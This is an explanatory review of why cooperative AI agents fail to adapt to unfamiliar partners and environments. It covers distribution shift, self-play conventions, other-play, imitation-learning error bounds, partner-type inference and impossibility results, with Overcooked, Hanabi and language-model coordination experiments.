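# Why AI teammates may fail to adapt to their partners and surroundings

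## What adapting to a partner and a setting requires

An AI teammate is an AI system that shares a task and its outcome with a partner, who may be a person or another AI system. It can do very well in the setting where it learned the task but badly once the partner or the setting changes. For example, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two players cook and serve onion soup. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, they paired people with agents that had learned the game by playing with copies of themselves. In a kitchen with two pots, these agents used only the top one, while people used both. The agent would wait for its partner to serve a soup from the top pot while the person was busy filling the bottom one.

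The agent could cook but lacked adaptability, the ability to change its behaviour usefully when its partner, task or surroundings differ from those in training. In *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 133 empirical papers on people and AI systems that pursue a shared goal. They judged adaptability to be a key requirement in real use that studies often under-examine. Much of the relevant work is in neighbouring fields, each of which uses its own terms.

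### Policies and shifts

An agent is a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. In most of the work discussed here, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights (the numbers inside it) until the policy earns a high reward, a score the designers give for good outcomes. Many systems stop learning once they are deployed, that is, put to use on their intended work.

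Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in a system's training and those it meets in use. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, give the example of a model that predicts electricity demand from past usage and weather, and fails when the climate changes or renewable energy spreads. To state the idea exactly, write X for the input and Y for the right answer. Training relies on the joint distribution P(X, Y) staying as it was, and it can change in two ways:

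- The inputs change, so that P(X) differs, but the right answer for any given input stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. A program that has learned to tell cats from dogs in photographs now receives cartoons. A cat is still a cat, but it looks like nothing in the training set.
- The right answer changes, so that P(Y | X) differs. This is concept shift. The word for a soft drink varies from one part of the United States to another, so a translation that is right in one region is wrong in the next.

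Both examples come from *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning. The chapter also shows that concept shift can be impossible to detect from the inputs alone. If the correct label for every "cat" picture became "dog" overnight and the pictures stayed the same, a system would need to see some consequence of its answers to detect the change. Even when the inputs do change, Tamang and colleagues note that the field has no settled best practice for detecting shift in complex real-world data.

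For systems that act, the two kinds tend to occur together. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) examines a network that controls traffic lights using the number of vehicles in each lane. When traffic volume changes, the network receives counts unlike those in its training. A familiar count may also lead to very different traffic over the next few minutes, so the signal the network learned to choose may no longer be the best one.

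Partner shift is the distribution shift that occurs when a partner behaves unlike the partners met in training, and it works in much the same way. The new partner steers the game into positions the agent has rarely seen. In familiar positions, the partner's next move is different, so the agent's best move is different too. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) describes this in terms of trajectories, the sequences of situations and actions that make up play. Training tunes a policy to the trajectories that one pair of policies produces, and replacing one member of the pair produces different trajectories. Environment shift is distribution shift caused by a change in the task or surroundings, such as a rearranged kitchen. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *distribution shift* notes, the source of a shift is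 largely separate from its form, so knowing that the partner is new does not show whether the inputs, the right answers or both have changed.

### Working with partners one has never met

The way to train a cooperative agent with the fewest resources is self-play, in which it acts together with copies of itself. The copies can settle on conventions, which are arbitrary ways of acting that work only if both partners follow them. Driving on the left or the right is the standard example, since either side works if everyone picks the same one. Two copies that learn together will pick a convention, but the reward doesn't favour the one a stranger would have chosen.

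Cross-play exposes failures to adapt by pairing agents from separate training runs, so that each meets a partner it has never seen. In the two-player version, the experimenter pairs run A's first player with run B's second, and B's first with A's second, then averages the scores. The runs may differ only in their random seed (the number that starts off the random choices in training) or in the whole training method, which makes the test harder. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, defend cross-play as a cheap stand-in for tests with people because agents that cannot work with another run of their own method are unlikely to work with a human. Success in cross-play is weaker evidence that agents will work with people, since two runs of one method may share habits that no person has.

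Zero-shot coordination means working well with a new partner from the first meeting, without further training. Ad hoc teamwork means cooperating with partners one did not train with and cannot reprogram. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) illustrates ad hoc teamwork with drop-in soccer, a match among strangers. The newcomer has had no chance to agree on roles beforehand. It can influence its teammates by how it plays but cannot change how they decide or learn. Everyone wants the team to win, even if one player also has a private bonus for scoring goals.

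Researchers disagree on how zero-shot coordination relates to ad hoc teamwork. Mirsky and colleagues class zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all players receive identical rewards. Hu and colleagues say that ad hoc teamwork usually involves learning about the partner during play, whereas a zero-shot agent starts with a finished policy, has no time to update it, and only has to suit partners whose designers were also preparing for strangers. Ni and colleagues use "zero-shot" for an agent that works out what its partner is like during the game, as long as its weights stay fixed. This looser usage is more practical, because a human player has usually not prepared for strangers in Hu's sense.

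To prepare an agent for unfamiliar partners, designers can change the partners it trains with. One option is a human proxy, a model trained on records of human play that stands in for a person in training or testing. Another is a partner population, a varied set of simulated partners, for instance agents from different training runs or copies saved early in the same run, when they were still unskilled.

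### Overcooked and Hanabi

Two games supply much of the evidence. In the version of Overcooked that Carroll and colleagues built, each player controls a cook on a small grid. At every time step a cook moves in one of four directions, stays put or "interacts" with whatever is in front of it. The players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving area, which earns both players 20 points. Onions and dishes never run out, so the score depends on how many soups the pair delivers in the time allowed, typically 400 steps. The five original kitchens make different demands:

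| Kitchen | What makes it hard |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The shared space is so tight that the cooks easily collide |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for some jobs than for others, and the pair must divide the work accordingly |
| Coordination Ring | The cooks travel between opposite corners and must agree on a direction |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can serve a soup alone |
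| Counter Circuit | The good strategy, passing onions across the counter, is not obvious |

Hanabi is a card game for two to five players who win or lose together. Bard, Foerster and colleagues proposed it as a test for AI in *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019). The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees everyone's hand except their own.

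On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays a card. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in one teammate's hand, which uses one of the team's eight information tokens. Discarding a card regains a token. A played card joins its stack if it is next in order; otherwise the team loses one of its three lives. The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or one round after the last card leaves the deck. Each card on a stack is worth one point, so a perfect score is 25. Under the published rules, a team that loses all three lives scores zero, but in much research it keeps its points, so scores from different papers are comparable only if they use the same rule.

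Tokens are too scarce for players to describe every card in full, so good teams use hints to convey more than their literal content. A player who hears "this card is red" may infer that it is playable now, since there was little other reason to mention it. People can often work that out on the spot, but other codes are pure convention. Hu and colleagues report that two self-play agents from separate runs interpreted the same colour hint differently. One used it to mean "discard your first card", and the other took it to mean "play your second".

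### Where adaptation can happen

The most thorough way to adapt a model is to change its weights, which engineers do by training it further on data from the new setting. For slow change, Dive into Deep Learning recommends starting from the existing weights and taking a few update steps on new data. If the task itself has changed into a different one, the best option may be to collect new labels and train from scratch. Either way, the model changes only between uses, which is too late to help its current partner. The new model can also fail on cases the old model got right. Update compatibility measures this as the share of those cases that the new model also gets right. A new model can be more accurate overall and still fail on cases where users had learned to rely on the old one.

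An agent can also adapt with its weights frozen, by using what it remembers from the current episode (one game, or one run of a task). A policy can take the whole history of the episode as its input, so the same policy can behave differently with different partners. The dominant method in ad hoc teamwork, as Mirsky and colleagues describe it, starts from a set of partner types, each a model of how such a partner acts. The agent gives each type a probability. After each move it observes, it multiplies each type's probability by the chance that this type would have made that move, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Suppose one type of Overcooked partner puts 90% of its onions in the top pot and the rest in the bottom pot, another puts only 20% in the top pot, and the agent starts at even odds. If the partner puts one onion in the bottom pot, the agent multiplies the first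 type's probability by 0.1 and the second's by 0.8. After rescaling, the second type's probability has risen from 1/2 to 8/9. The method's weakness is that the probabilities sum to one even if the real partner resembles none of the types.

Doing well with many partners does not prove that an agent is adapting to them. Ni and colleagues warn that an agent trained with a population of partners may settle on a static, generalist policy, a single way of playing that works tolerably with every partner but is not especially suited to any of them.

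A language model can also adapt through the text it receives. Instructions, the conversation so far and saved notes all affect what it does next, again without any change to the weights. A language-model agent is a language model that can use tools and take several steps towards a goal, and two such agents can discuss who does what. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) treats this as ad hoc teamwork in natural language between agents that share neither training nor an agreed protocol. Talking also has drawbacks, and one measure of them is the coordination gap, the difference between what one agent achieves alone and what two achieve on the same total work.

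Finally, the person can adapt to the machine. Some of the agents that Carroll and colleagues trained always carried soup along the same route, even when a human cook was standing in it, and people learned to keep out of the way. Flathmann and McNeese, in *Understanding the Criticality of Human Adaptation when Designing Human-Centered AI Teammates*, argue that designers should treat people's ability to adapt as part of the design. Human adaptation complicates measurement, because a team's score can rise even if the machine is as rigid as before. It can also cause distribution shift. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of a lender whose model has found that people in Oxford shoes repay their loans. Once applicants learn this, they all wear Oxfords, and shoes no longer predict repayment.

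### Three failures that look alike

When a team does badly after a change, the AI system may have failed to detect the change, detected it but had no suitable behaviour to switch to, or switched in a way its partner could not follow. A guessing game from Ni and colleagues helps to separate these causes. One agent, Alice, sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends a signal, A, B, C or D. The other, Bob, either guesses the number, for one point if right and minus one if wrong, or passes for zero. The pair plays 16 rounds, and the number is revealed at the end of each.

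Suppose Bob trained with an Alice who sent A, B, C, D for 1, 2, 3, 4, and now meets one who swaps B and C. If Bob's policy doesn't use the revealed numbers, he will keep decoding as before, getting 1 and 4 right and 2 and 3 wrong, for an average of zero. If the policy detects the mismatch but has no second code, Bob can pass on B and C and collect the points for A and D, half of what is available. Now suppose Alice can adapt too, which goes beyond the original game. If Bob switches to Alice's code in the same round as Alice switches to Bob's, their codes still differ and the average is zero again, although either switch alone would have worked.

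The score alone does not show whether an agent failed to notice a change in its partner or mistimed its response, but an experimenter can learn more by varying the partner and what the agent is told. If the agent recovers once it is told which partner it has, it had failed to recognise that partner. If it still does badly with a partner who never changes and whose type it knows, it lacks a suitable behaviour. If it does well with fixed partners but badly with ones who adapt, the problem is probably how its changes and its partner's fit together. For the agent at the top pot, Carroll and colleagues point to over-specialisation in self-play. That explanation would fit a policy that did not register the person at the other pot, and equally one that had no other way of playing.

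## What theory shows about working with an unknown partner

A team's score alone is often not enough to explain why the team failed. But in games small enough to solve by hand, we can calculate the best that any agent could do with a stranger. We can then distinguish failures that better training could remove from those that no agent could avoid.

### When a partner makes a mistake

Self-play has produced agents that beat the best people at chess, Go and poker, even when the agents never faced a human opponent in training. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this works because the games are competitive. In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. They illustrate their argument with two small game trees. In each, the agent chooses left or right, and then the person chooses left or right.

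In the competitive tree, the person wants the agent's score to be as low as possible. The agent assumes the person will reply perfectly to each of its moves, so it goes right, expecting to get 3. The person then picks the wrong branch, and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative tree, both players receive the same reward. The agent goes left because the best outcome, worth 8, is on that side, and it expects the person to complete the plan. The person picks the other branch, and both get 1, the worst possible outcome.

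The pattern doesn't depend on these numbers. Write u(a, b) for the agent's score when it plays a and the person replies with b. A competitive agent picks the move whose lowest possible score is highest. Its forecast is therefore a minimum, and an unexpected reply can only match it or beat it. A cooperative agent that trusts its partner picks the move with the highest possible score, so its forecast is a maximum, and an unexpected reply can only match it or fall short. (The competitive guarantee assumes a perfect calculation, which a trained network only approximates.)

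A cooperative agent can protect itself by planning for its partner's mistakes. If the person takes the wrong branch with probability p, going left is worth 8(1 − p) + 1p, or 8 − 7p, on average. If going right guaranteed 5, a figure not in the original tree, left would be better only when p was below 3/7. The agent therefore needs to know something about its partner as well as the game, which is why Carroll and colleagues went on to train agents with a human proxy.

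### The lever game and other-play

Two players who make no mistakes can still fail to coordinate. Hu and colleagues imagine two strangers who each pick one of ten levers without talking. If they pick the same lever, they score the points it is worth, and otherwise they score nothing. When every lever is worth 1 point, they can do no better than choose at random, which gives an average score of 0.1 points.

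If one of the ten levers gives a reward of 0.9 and the other nine give 1.0, copies that train together will settle on one of the nine, and which one depends on the random seed. Two agents from separate runs then choose the same lever one time in nine, for an average reward of about 0.11. They could have scored 0.9 every time by choosing the 0.9 lever, which both could have found independently because it is the only one with that reward. Self-play steers agents away from it because a pair in training can always get a slightly higher reward from another lever. When Hu and colleagues ran the game with 30 random seeds, the self-play agents scored 1.0 in training but failed with partners from other runs.

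J(π₁, π₂) is the expected total reward when the first player follows policy π₁ and the second follows π₂. A prime marks a policy from a second, independent training run, and E means the average.

| Objective | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | maximise J(π₁, π₂) | Do well with the partner from the same run |
| Cross-play | ½ E[J(π₁, π₂′) + J(π₁′, π₂)] | Average score after two runs swap partners |
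| Other-play | maximise E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))] over random φ | Do well with a partner whose labels are scrambled |

Other-play is a training method that Hu and colleagues designed to do well in cross-play. It pairs an agent with a partner whose actions may be relabelled in any way that leaves the game unchanged. In the lever game, the nine levers that pay 1.0 can be reshuffled, but the 0.9 lever has to stay where it is. An agent that always pulls lever 3, one of the nine, matches its partner one time in nine on average, so it scores 1/9. An agent that always pulls the 0.9 lever matches its partner under every relabelling and scores 0.9. An agent that pulls the 0.9 lever only half the time, and otherwise picks at random among the other nine, would earn about 0.25 with another of its kind.

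The training program gives each agent its own random relabelling at the start of every episode. For Hanabi, Hu and colleagues shuffled the five colours, since the rules treat them all alike. This removes any convention that gives red a different meaning from blue. Agents can still learn a convention that treats all colours the same, and one of the other-play agents used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card".

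Hu and colleagues also offer a proof that other-play is the best method that independent designers could agree on. Suppose the designers use the same learning method but have no shared names for the levers. The method can't favour one 1.0 lever over another, so it is equally likely to produce any relabelled version of a policy. Other-play maximises the average over exactly those versions. The argument assumes that someone has listed the game's symmetries in advance and that the partner's designer has also chosen other-play. If the partner comes from ordinary self-play, it will choose a 1.0 lever, so choosing the 0.9 lever earns nothing. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that the best reply to a population of self-play agents is to pick at random among the 1.0 levers.

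Treutlein and colleagues also found a gap in the proof, which assumes that other-play has a single best solution. Their counterexample is a game with two levers and two rounds. The players earn 1 point in a round if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they don't, and before the second round each sees what the other pulled. In the first round they can only guess, so they average zero. If they match, they no longer need labels to tell the levers apart, because one is the lever they both just pulled. They can then both repeat that lever or both switch to the other. Either plan guarantees a point after a match and averages zero after a mismatch, so each is worth 0.5 over the whole game, and other-play gives no basis for choosing between them.

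If one player repeats and the other switches, they fail in the second round every time they matched in the first, and their average falls to −0.5. A method that learns each plan half the time would average zero in cross-play, no better than guessing. In Hanabi, other-play agents scored about 8 points lower with agents from other runs than with their own training partners. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that ties like this, and not just imperfect training, may account for the gap.

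Treutlein and colleagues repaired the method by adding a tie-break. Each designer trains several policies, scores them with a neural network whose random starting weights all the designers share, and keeps the policy with the highest score. The researchers proved that this is optimal for the problem as they had formalised it, and in two toy games it brought cross-play scores close to the theoretical best. But they also argued against this solution, because a shared random seed is itself an arbitrary convention, and zero-shot coordination was meant to work without those. They would prefer that designers share general ideas about learning but not seeds, parameters or code. They admit that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague, so the revised problem has no exact statement yet.

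So the claim for other-play is narrower than its proof first suggested. It removes conventions based on interchangeable labels when both partners use it, but it doesn't make every pair of sensible agents compatible.

### How small errors in imitation add up

If a group's conventions are arbitrary, an agent could copy them. The simplest way is behaviour cloning, in which a network learns from records of play to predict what a person would do in each situation. Researchers build many human proxies this way. But a copy with a low error rate can still play poorly over a long episode.

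*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) restates a bound, proved by Ross and Bagnell in 2010, on how far an AI that copies an expert can fall below the expert's score. Let an episode have H steps, each worth at most one point, and let ε be the probability that the copy picks the wrong action in any given situation. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the copy scores at most the smaller of H and εH² points below the expert, up to a constant factor.

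The square comes from mistakes that the copy can't undo. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If the copy never recovers, it loses all H − t + 1 remaining steps. A longer episode has more steps at which the first mistake could happen and more steps to lose afterwards.

In an episode of 200 steps with an error rate of 0.001 per step, the expected loss would be εH = 0.2 points if each mistake lost points only on the step where it happened. The quadratic expression gives εH² = 40. The exact sum of the series is about 19, roughly half of that, because a first mistake falls on average near the middle of the episode. Doubling the episode to 400 steps would double the linear figure to 0.4 and quadruple the quadratic one to 160.

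Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trace the problem to ordinary statistical learning's assumption that each example is drawn independently from the same distribution. An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so a mistake causes distribution shift by taking the agent to situations that the expert's records don't cover, where further mistakes are more likely. The paper's remedy is to train the policy to do well on the observations its own actions produce. Such methods need an expert who can answer questions during training, and according to *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, even these methods cannot improve on behaviour cloning in the worst case.

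The loss in a real task depends on whether the copy can recover from its mistakes. If a cook who takes a wrong turn needs five steps to get back on course, the expected loss over 200 steps is about 0.2 × 5, or 1 point, and the quadratic figure is far too pessimistic. But some mistakes trap the copy. The human proxies that Carroll and colleagues trained sometimes repeated one action indefinitely, such as walking into each other, until the researchers made stuck proxies move at random. The bound also assumes an expert with fixed habits. People vary their play, so a copy can mispredict a person's action and still make a good move.

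### Guessing what type of partner it is

An agent that can't copy its partner may still be able to recognise what type of partner it has. It can keep a list of possible types and update the probability of each as it observes the partner. This works quickly when the partner's type is on the list and doesn't change.

Suppose an agent in the Coordination Ring kitchen considers two types of partner, one that walks clockwise on 90% of trips and one that walks anticlockwise on 90%. The real partner alternates, perhaps because they carry an onion to the pot and then walk back the way they came. The agent starts at 50% for each type. After the partner goes clockwise, the probability of the clockwise type rises to 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 90%. After the partner goes anticlockwise on the next trip, the products for the two types are equal (0.1 × 0.9 and 0.9 × 0.1), so the probability drops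 back to 50%. It will swing between 90% and 50% for as long as the partner keeps alternating.

More data doesn't help, and half of the agent's predictions are worse than chance. Whenever it is 90% sure that the partner is the clockwise type, it predicts another clockwise trip with 82% probability, and the partner then goes the other way. The agent fails differently with a partner who picks a direction by tossing a coin. Each trip multiplies or divides the odds between the two types by 9, so the odds depend on how many more trips have gone one way than the other. After 100 trips that difference is typically about 8, which gives odds of more than 40 million to one, so the agent is practically certain of the partner's type even though the partner is neither type.

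Adding the missing type would fix the first case. If the list had included "reverses direction on 90% of trips" with a starting probability of just 1%, eight trips would have raised that probability to about 97%. But the designer has to think of the type first, and the list is much harder to write when partners learn. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, describe a circular problem for an agent, Alice, whose partner, Bob, is also modelling her. Alice can predict Bob only if her list includes his true beliefs about her strategy. Her strategy depends on her list, so what the list must include depends on the list itself.

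A partner may also switch from one listed type to another. After 20 clockwise trips, the agent would need to see 20 anticlockwise ones to return to even odds. One solution is to return a little probability to every type after each update. If the agent blends in 2% of an even split each time, no type falls below 1%, and three anticlockwise trips raise its belief in the new type to around 90%. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) tested one such rule, called fixed-share, in a modified Overcooked. Halfway through an episode, the researchers replaced one simulated partner with another that had different preferences. A version of the agent without the rule could not update its belief to the new partner and earned less in the second half. Such a rule helps when partners change type, but the agent still has to describe everyone in terms of its list,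 so the alternating cook would still fool it.

### Partners who adapt back

An agent could drop the list and learn from experience which of its own actions pay off with this partner. Loftin and Oliehoek asked whether any learning method can do this reliably when the partner is learning too. They proved that none can, under these assumptions:

- Alice and Bob play the same game for ever, and what counts is Alice's long-run average payoff. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1.
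- Alice knows the payoffs but not Bob's strategy, which may depend on everything that has happened so far.
- Bob is forgiving. Whatever Alice has done before, if she commits to one action for good, her long-run average will approach a value that depends only on that action.
- Whoever chooses Bob's strategy knows Alice's learning method.

The third assumption rules out an easy way to make Alice fail. Without it, Bob could cooperate if she starts with the right lever and punish her forever if she doesn't. She would have to guess, and one wrong guess would ruin the game. Loftin and Oliehoek wanted a result that holds even when no mistake is permanent.

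The proof measures failure by regret, the difference between what Alice earns and what she would have earned by sticking to the best single action from the start. It uses the lever game with N levers that all pay 1. Against a method that eventually settles on one lever, Bob pulls levers at random until Alice has almost certainly settled. From then on, he matches her only on the lever she was least likely to settle on. With ten levers, Alice will probably be earning about 0.1 at some other lever, with nothing in her experience to show that this one would have paid 1. Her regret is at least about 0.8.

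Alice could keep trying every lever for ever. Bob then works out how long she is likely to stay at her current lever and pulls at random for that long. If she stayed at any lever a little longer, he would join her and she would earn 1 in every round, but she almost always leaves first, so her regret is about 0.9. Making each trial longer doesn't help, since Bob can wait longer to match.

One of Bob's two strategies still works against methods that settle or not by chance, but with a weaker guarantee. In general, for any game size N of at least 3, there is a game in which every learning method has some forgiving partner against whom its regret is at least ½[(N − 2)/N − δ]², where δ can be as small as one likes. This bound is about 0.06 for three levers and 0.32 for ten, and it approaches 0.5 as the number of levers grows.

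Earlier methods had guarantees, but only if a trial of some fixed length is enough to judge an action, whatever happened before. Loftin and Oliehoek show that fictitious play, one of the simplest learning rules, breaks this condition. Under this rule, Bob gives the best reply to the mix of actions Alice has used so far. If she has pulled lever 1 for 100 rounds and then tries lever 2, he stays at lever 1 for about another 100 rounds, until lever 2 has become her more common choice. After a 50-round trial, she would conclude that lever 2 is worthless. A patient Alice would win this Bob over, unlike the saboteurs in the proof, but his behavior shows that a fair trial can take very long even with an ordinary learner.

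The theorem concerns the worst case, in which Bob is an odd partner who has studied Alice's method in detail and uses that knowledge to make the team do badly. Against methods that leave settling to chance, his strategy may even be one that no computer could carry out. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some computable method could succeed with every computable, forgiving partner. They also suggest excluding partners like this Bob by requiring partners to adapt for a reason. For example, a partner might use a complicated strategy only if he expects it to earn more than a simple one.

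*On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) addresses the reply that real partners form a narrower class. It considers a population that meets two conditions. First, each member does nearly as well as the best fixed action would have done against the same partner's play. Second, any two members paired together do about as well as they would under some stable arrangement that could not be improved for both at once. The second condition rules out the saboteur, because saboteurs would do badly with each other. The players' payoffs can differ and are private, which is more realistic than a single known reward.

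Even in a population of reasonable agents that meets these conditions, an unprepared newcomer can run into the same difficulty as in the lever game. The members might begin each meeting with a secret handshake, a few opening moves that signal what they want. If a newcomer gets the handshake wrong, its partner takes it for an impostor and switches to a safe but less rewarding way of playing.

Watching members play each other first does help. In Loftin and colleagues' approach, the newcomer imitates a member only until the pair has reached a good arrangement, then commits to that arrangement. A partner who avoids regret will either stay with it or move to something better. This approach needs far fewer examples than full imitation, which would require the newcomer to learn a response to every possible history. The number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the game. Imitating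 for fewer steps should also reduce compounding error. At an error rate of 0.001 per step, the newcomer has an 18% chance of making at least one mistake in 200 steps, but only a 2% chance in 20.

The 2024 result seems the better guide to working with people, who mostly do manage to cooperate with each other. Its conditions are still demanding, because the newcomer needs records of that population's play, including what each player wanted. Avoiding regret is also a property of long interactions, so the result may not apply to someone who plays a single short game with an unfamiliar agent.

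### A coordinator during play

The agents discussed so far have had to work everything out from each other's actions. Lee, Sathish and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this restriction is unnecessary in many workplaces. The standard method for training a cooperative team uses information about the whole system, but once deployed, each agent acts only on what it can observe itself. In a warehouse or a data centre, the operator usually still monitors everything after deployment. Lee and colleagues propose using that information to run a coordinator, a separate program that periodically sends each agent a role or a goal and lets the agent choose its own actions.

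In a game with N identical agents and N lanes, an agent alone in its lane earns 1 point, and each agent in a shared lane loses c points. Identical agents with identical observations will follow identical policies, so the best they can do is choose lanes at random. With four agents and c = 1, each agent has a 58% chance of a collision, and the team averages −0.625 points in total. If a coordinator assigns the lanes, the team earns the full 4 points. Without a coordinator, each agent's chance of a collision rises towards 63% as the team grows.

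Lee and colleagues acknowledge that fixed roles would solve this version just as well. Their main argument concerns a second version, in which the correct assignment changes every 25 steps and the agents can't observe it. Roles from training go out of date, and no amount of extra training helps, because the agents never receive the information they need. Lee and colleagues call this the recoverability gap. A coordinator that sends new roles every k steps restores the team within about k steps of a change. If k is greater than 25, it misses some changes completely.

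The arithmetic is sound, but the game makes the coordinator's job easy by letting it observe the correct assignment directly. A real coordinator would have to infer the assignment from delayed and incomplete data. The gap would also be smaller where agents could work out the change from their own observations or a teammate's behaviour. Lee and colleagues limit their claim to teams with a single operator, and exclude settings such as autonomous driving, where each vehicle plans for itself. The argument is harder still to apply to teams that include a person, because monitoring records where people are and what they have done, but not what they intend. A person can also ignore an assignment, and although the paper allows for coordinators that only advise, advice works only if people follow it.

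### From small games to people

Other-play and the impossibility theorem both concern players who can use only payoffs and past moves. People usually know more. Hu and colleagues mention the economist Thomas Schelling's question about where to meet a friend you have lost in New York City. The payoffs don't favour any street corner, but people can use what they know about the city and each other. In the lever game, two people might both choose the first lever on the left. The proof that strangers can't coordinate on a 1.0 lever assumes that the levers have no left-to-right order.

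Language models also have access to the meanings of words, and *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests how they use them. In one game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. She can signal at no loss by switching a light on or leaving it off, or she can give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Either player can also quit for a small reward. "On means cat" and "on means dog" are equally good codes, but the players haven't agreed on either. If Bob reads the signal correctly with probability p, signalling earns an average of 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 points. Removing the wall guarantees 5, so Alice should signal only if p is above 75%.

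Most pairs of different models scored well below the guaranteed score of 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, noted that neither code had an inherent advantage but used "on means cat", while GPT-5.2, as Bob, called "on means dog" the natural convention. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, removed the wall, as the theory recommends. Among newer models, more reasoning effort made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove it more often, while GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2. Hayler and colleagues caution that the game doesn't distinguish poor reasoning about the partner from a failure to notice that no shared code exists.

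The wording mattered too. When the researchers replaced "light on" and "light off" with "red light" and "blue light", the GPT models removed the wall more often, and translating the game into German changed the behaviour of other models. The payoffs were the same in all three versions, so an analysis of the payoffs alone would give the same answer for each. Meaningful labels can also make coordination harder. In another game, the players could coordinate on a suggestive label or on a feature of the payoffs, and agents that chose inconsistently between the two did worse with each other. Giving all the agents the same short written statement of general coordination principles led them to choose the safe 5 in the cat-and-dog game. In effect, they had agreed on a learning method in advance, as Hu's designers do.

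A theorem can establish that an unlucky pairing exists, or that a choice is best under stated assumptions, but not how often a person will behave like the partner in the proof. In the cat-and-dog game, Alice's calculated threshold is 75%. Whether human Bobs read "light on" the same way more than 75% of the time depends on their habits, their language and what they believe about Alice, so finding out requires having people play the game.

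## Simulation tests with new partners and new layouts

### Strangers at Hanabi

By 2020, agents that learned Hanabi through self-play averaged about 24 points out of 25. Hu and colleagues tested how well such agents played with partners they hadn't trained with. They used the leading self-play method, the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), to train 12 agents, with three random seeds for each of four network designs. They then paired the agents in every combination, for 10,000 games per pair. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their own training partners and 2.52 with the others.

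They also tried two additions to SAD, separately and together. The first, other-play, relabels the colours at random during training. The second is an extra task in which the agent predicts whether each of its own cards is playable, discardable or still unknown.

| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
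| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The results in the second-to-last column do not predict those in the last. Other-play recovered much of the lost score, and card prediction recovered slightly more, although it has nothing to do with partners. Hu and colleagues think card prediction encourages agents to act on what they know about the cards, which would leave less room for private codes.

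*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) went further and trained agents that use no conventions at all. In three-player Hanabi, they scored 20.52 with their own copies and 20.41 with agents from other runs, while other-play agents scored 23.98 and 17.36. Giving up conventions lowered scores with copies by about 3.5 points and raised scores with agents from other runs by about 3. But with Clone Bot, which imitates human play, the convention-free agents scored only 13.10, against 12.18 for other-play. A method's agents can score almost as well across runs as with their own copies and still do poorly with a partner that plays in a human style.

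Most cross-play tests change only the random seed, but separate development teams would also write different code. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether such differences matter for agents trained with other-play. They used 22 versions of the training program to train 176 agents in Yokai, a newer cooperative game, and discarded the 11 versions whose agents played badly even with their own training partners. Among the rest, the average score was 4.89 when agents from the same version played together and 4.85 when the agents came from different versions. This is reassuring, but the test covers only one game and one method, and a single team chose all the variations, so code from independent teams would probably differ more.

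Language models may have less of this problem. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) put one Grok 3 Mini agent into Hanabi teams of o4-mini agents. Teams of only Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points, teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3, and the mixed teams scored in between. The evidence is preliminary and comes from one pair of older models. One possible reason is that neither model had learned the game by playing with copies of itself, so neither relied on private conventions that a new partner wouldn't know.

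### Training with a varied set of partners

Hu and colleagues also trained Hanabi agents in a population, but this didn't produce high cross-play scores. Populations have done better in Overcooked. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, introduced a method called fictitious co-play:

1. Train several agents separately by self-play, each from a different random seed, so that they can settle on different conventions.
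2. Save a copy of each agent early in training, another midway and another at the end, so that the set includes beginners as well as experts.
3. Freeze all the copies and train a new agent with partners drawn from the set.

The partners are frozen, so only the new agent learns to adjust. It is trained to maximise its average score over the set of partners, so what it learns depends on which partners the set contains.

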